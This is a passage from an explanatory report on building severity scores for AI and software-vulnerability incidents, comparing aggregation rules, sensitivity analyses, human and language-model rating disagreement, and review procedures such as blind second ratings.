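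Among the five example incidents, the hospital deaths (A), the lorry crash (D) and the pension loss (E) should all rank above the home assistant (B). The equal-weight average gets all three pairs wrong, the complement product gets only the D and B pair wrong, and the sum of squares gets all three right. The list of test pairs shouldn't include the benefits case (C) and the lorry crash (D), since reasonable people disagree about which should rank higher.

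Passing three pairs is weak evidence, especially if the designers adjusted the formula until it passed. It is safer to hold back half of the pairs and use them only once, on the final version.

### Varying all the choices at once

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to do the third step for country rankings. A program randomly picks a way to rescale the data, an indicator to leave out (or none), a set of weights and an aggregation rule. It then recalculates the ranking and repeats the process many times. Varying all four choices together reveals effects that appear only when two of them change at once.

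The handbook's example is an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th under a plain sum, 9th under a method based on pairwise comparisons and 16th under the geometric mean. The top four countries are the same under all three rules, though their order differs. The OECD summarises such changes by the average number of places countries move, which is about three between the sum and the geometric mean.

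The average shift barely changes if only the worst incident moves, so designers should also report what happens to the top few incidents and to each agreed pair.

Suppose they have chosen a weighted sum of amounts but are unsure about three things. The level ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10 (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). The weights could be equal or could be the earlier swing weights, with a 50% chance of each. And there is a 10% chance that a second assessor would rate the lorry crash's three deaths at level 3 instead of 4. The results are:

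| Order | Share of runs in which it holds |
|---|---|
| A above B | 100% |
| E above B | 100% |
| D above B | 98% |
| D above C | 80% |

The pairs whose order the runs agree on are safe to report, but anyone who publishes D above C should add that the order reverses in 20% of the runs. Sensitivity analysis can then show how much each uncertainty contributes to those reversals. Fixing the rating for deaths at level 4 reduces them from 20% to 11%, and fixing the level ratio at 10 instead reduces them to 10%. Settling that one rating would therefore help about as much as settling the level ratio.

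This exercise should include only rules that passed the second step. The geometric mean gives the hospital deaths a score of zero, so including it would make every result look unstable for no good reason.

### How much human raters disagree

The 10% chance of a different rating may be an underestimate. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users rate four flaws each from short descriptions. People split roughly 60 to 40 on whether the damage could cross a security boundary (the scope metric) for all five flaws examined. The agreement coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement, was below 0.1 for each flaw.

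Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the same flaws, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 moved to a higher band and 24 to a lower one, so the changes look more like noise than bias.

Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and metrics that experts found difficult, so typical ratings are probably more consistent than this. Years of CVSS experience made no difference to accuracy. People who used the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Designers of an incident score could put the level definitions on the rating form itself, where assessors are likely to see them.

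Large databases show similar disagreement. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from the organisations that published the flaws. Of the 43,997 flaws with scores from both sources, 26,931 (61%) had different scores. Scores also varied within individual organisations. Of Microsoft's 159 groups of flaws that shared a description, a type of weakness and a product, 75 contained different ratings.

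Some of these differences are correct. A company may switch on a protection by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit in its own product, and a generic description can hide real differences between flaws. Scores can also differ because NVD analysts may assume the worst case when a description leaves something out. An incident form should let assessors choose "unknown", because otherwise a poorly reported incident could score higher than a well-documented one.

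Agreement between publishing organisations and the NVD seems to be improving. Before 2025, 48% of the organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric. Since then, 16% have, and descriptions have become longer. The improvement in agreement may be partly an artefact, because a flaw that the NVD didn't score separately is counted as agreement.

### Ratings by language models

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) gave an early estimate of the errors in the language-model ratings that MIT's tracker uses. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Some ratings differed by more, and errors were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. With a level ratio of 10, an error of one or two levels puts the estimated harm off by a factor of 10 or 100.

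MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and lists an article on this as forthcoming. The main evidence published so far is a pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers separately rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of ratings. Eight models rated the same incidents, and several matched or exceeded the human benchmark on severity.

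That benchmark was low, since the two reviewers' severity ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the agreed ratings but measures each reviewer against the other, who also makes errors. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation and the reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer's ratings would correlate with the true severity at about 0.56. In that case, a model could score above 0.31 and still be less accurate than either reviewer.

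Ten incidents are also too few to show how often a model misses a catastrophe. MIT presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one. MIT also warns that models tend to use only a narrow part of the rating scale, which would be a particular problem for extreme incidents.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested an easier task, deciding whether an incident matched a monitoring question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, it reports an average kappa of 0.69 between the model and people, compared with 0.56 between people. The paper calls this a sanity check because so few raters took part.

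The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models score 240 reports from a site that pays people to find software flaws. The best prompt produced the right severity band for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included one worked example, no model scored more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low.

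Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low score needs evidence that no such route exists. Reports seldom provide that evidence, and their writers often describe what a flaw could lead to. The eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but a newer model made the same kind of mistake in a follow-up test, inferring an account takeover that the report's writer never claimed and scoring the flaw 6.1. When the report separated the writer's claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. Mylius had a similar experience with incidents and now has the model rate severity from a structured list of harms, without the original reports' commentary.

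Models can rate risks too low as well as too high. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. Designers therefore have to measure the bias on their own material.

Using several models may not help much either. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 31,000 software flaws and found that the models tended to get many of the same ones wrong. Combining the models' answers improved the results only slightly.

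### What rating errors do to the maximum and the mean

The best statistical argument against the maximum rule is that random errors inflate the score. Suppose an incident is truly at level 2 on thirteen attributes, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of the ratings averages 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.14, because the errors mostly cancel out. The maximum is the rating with the largest upward error, so it averages about 2.83.

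Averaging over many incidents won't remove this bias, because it affects all of them. With four attributes, the maximum averages 2.51. Adding nine more raises the average score by about a third of a level, even though the harm is the same.

This matters for MIT's tracker, which lets readers sort incidents by their highest single severity rating. Sorting this way applies the maximum rule, which compares levels across categories, although Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in each.

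The mean, by contrast, responds too little to a single catastrophic harm. If one of the thirteen harms is truly at level 5 and the rest are still at 2, the mean rises only from 2 to 2.23. With the same random errors, an incident with all thirteen harms at level 2 would outrank this one about 12% of the time under the mean, but less than once in 5,000 times under the maximum rule.

The maximum is much less reliable lower down the scale. An incident with one harm at level 3 should outrank one with thirteen harms at level 2, but errors of this size reverse the order nearly 40% of the time.

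Rating errors bias a sum of amounts upward. With a level ratio of 10, overrating a harm by one level adds far more than underrating it by one level takes away. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels nearly double the average total at that ratio, and raise it by about 16% at a ratio of 3. A monthly series could therefore show rising harm only because the ratings had become less consistent.

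These calculations assume independent errors. If a model overrates all thirteen harms by half a level because the report is alarming, the mean is also half a level too high.

### Second reviews and probabilities

A second review of every top rating removes most false alarms without much extra work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents are truly catastrophic. The first assessor recognises 9 of them but also gives a top rating to 2% of the others, which is about 20 incidents. Only 29 incidents then need a second review. If the second assessor makes errors at the same rate, independently of the first, fewer than one false alarm will remain on average.

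The second assessor would also wrongly reject about one of the nine real catastrophes. So when the two assessors disagree, a third person should decide, and the incident should keep its high priority until then. The assessors should also check a sample of incidents rated one level below the top, because the first assessor missed a catastrophe, which this review wouldn't catch. The second assessor shouldn't see the first rating. Running the same model twice doesn't count as an independent review, because a model can consistently repeat a mistake. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94% of repeated runs.

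Assessors can also give probabilities instead of a single level, such as 20% for level 3, 70% for level 4 and 10% for level 5. Reporting only the most likely level would hide the chance of a catastrophe. If each level counts ten times as much as the one below, the expected amount is 200 + 7,000 + 10,000 = 17,200, compared with 10,000 for a certain level 4. A team could send any incident with more than a 5% chance of level 5 to a second assessor. It should later check whether about one in ten incidents given a 10% chance of level 5 turned out to be level 5.

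Publishing the ratings lets other people try different weights and check the arithmetic, which models can get wrong. Feng and colleagues found that two models gave a score of 9.8 for one combination of CVSS ratings whose correct score is 10.0. A model can suggest the ratings, but ordinary software should calculate the score.

### Stated weights and actual influence

The ratings also show how much each attribute affects the ranking, which can be very different from its weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who scores staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. Publications then account for 23% of the variation in the final score, while teaching and administration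 account for 66% each. (The figures overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) Teaching and administration count for more because lecturers who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and so gain on both.

In the five example incidents, rights and privacy ratings account for more than 99% of the variation in equal-weight average scores, and physical harm accounts for about 1%, although both have a weight of 0.25. This is because the average gives higher scores to incidents with several moderate harms, and those happen to be the incidents with rights violations.

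Changing the weights often can't give each part of an index its stated influence. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this in five real indices. For four of the five, at least one weight would have had to be negative.

Designers of a severity score shouldn't try to equalise the influence of its attributes, because some harms are rare. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has a direct environmental rating above Negligible, and giving environmental harm as much influence as financial harm would make that incident's score very high. According to the OECD handbook, the weights in a weighted sum are trade-offs between attributes, and swing weighting already sets them that way. The influence figures are more useful for spotting attributes that nearly always rise together, because assessors may be counting the same harm twice.

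### Symptoms of a bad rule

| Symptom | Test |
|---|---|
| Most scores fall in one band | Score 100 real incidents and count how many land in each band. |
| Relabelling the levels changes the order | Replace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and compare the rankings. |
| A worse harm lowers the score | Raise each rating by one level in every possible combination and check that the score never falls. |
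| Assessors choose ratings to reach a band | Hide the score during rating, and have someone with no stake in the result rate a sample again. |

Any weighted sum can fail the relabelling test, even a good one. Failing doesn't automatically disqualify a rule, but it does mean that somebody has to justify the numbers. The equal-weight average fails because it puts C and B first with the old labels and last with the new ones. The maximum, worst-first comparison and decision tables always pass.

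The third test takes 4,320 comparisons for four harms with six levels each, which a computer can do instantly. A rule that averages only the harms that occurred fails this test, because a single harm at level 5 scores 5, but adding a second harm at level 1 lowers the score to 3.

The last symptom, choosing ratings to get a wanted score, is the hardest to prove. One participant in the study by Wunder and colleagues admitted to choosing "Physical" as the attack vector just to force a Low score. The rating was false, but the Low score may have been sensible, because several participants didn't consider the flaw a real vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who report flaws for a monetary reward may do the opposite and emphasise the impact to qualify for it. A cluster of scores just below a reporting threshold is suspicious, but the formula could also be the cause, because some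 formulas produce certain scores much more often than others. Comparing the original ratings with blind ones shows whether the formula or the assessors caused the cluster.
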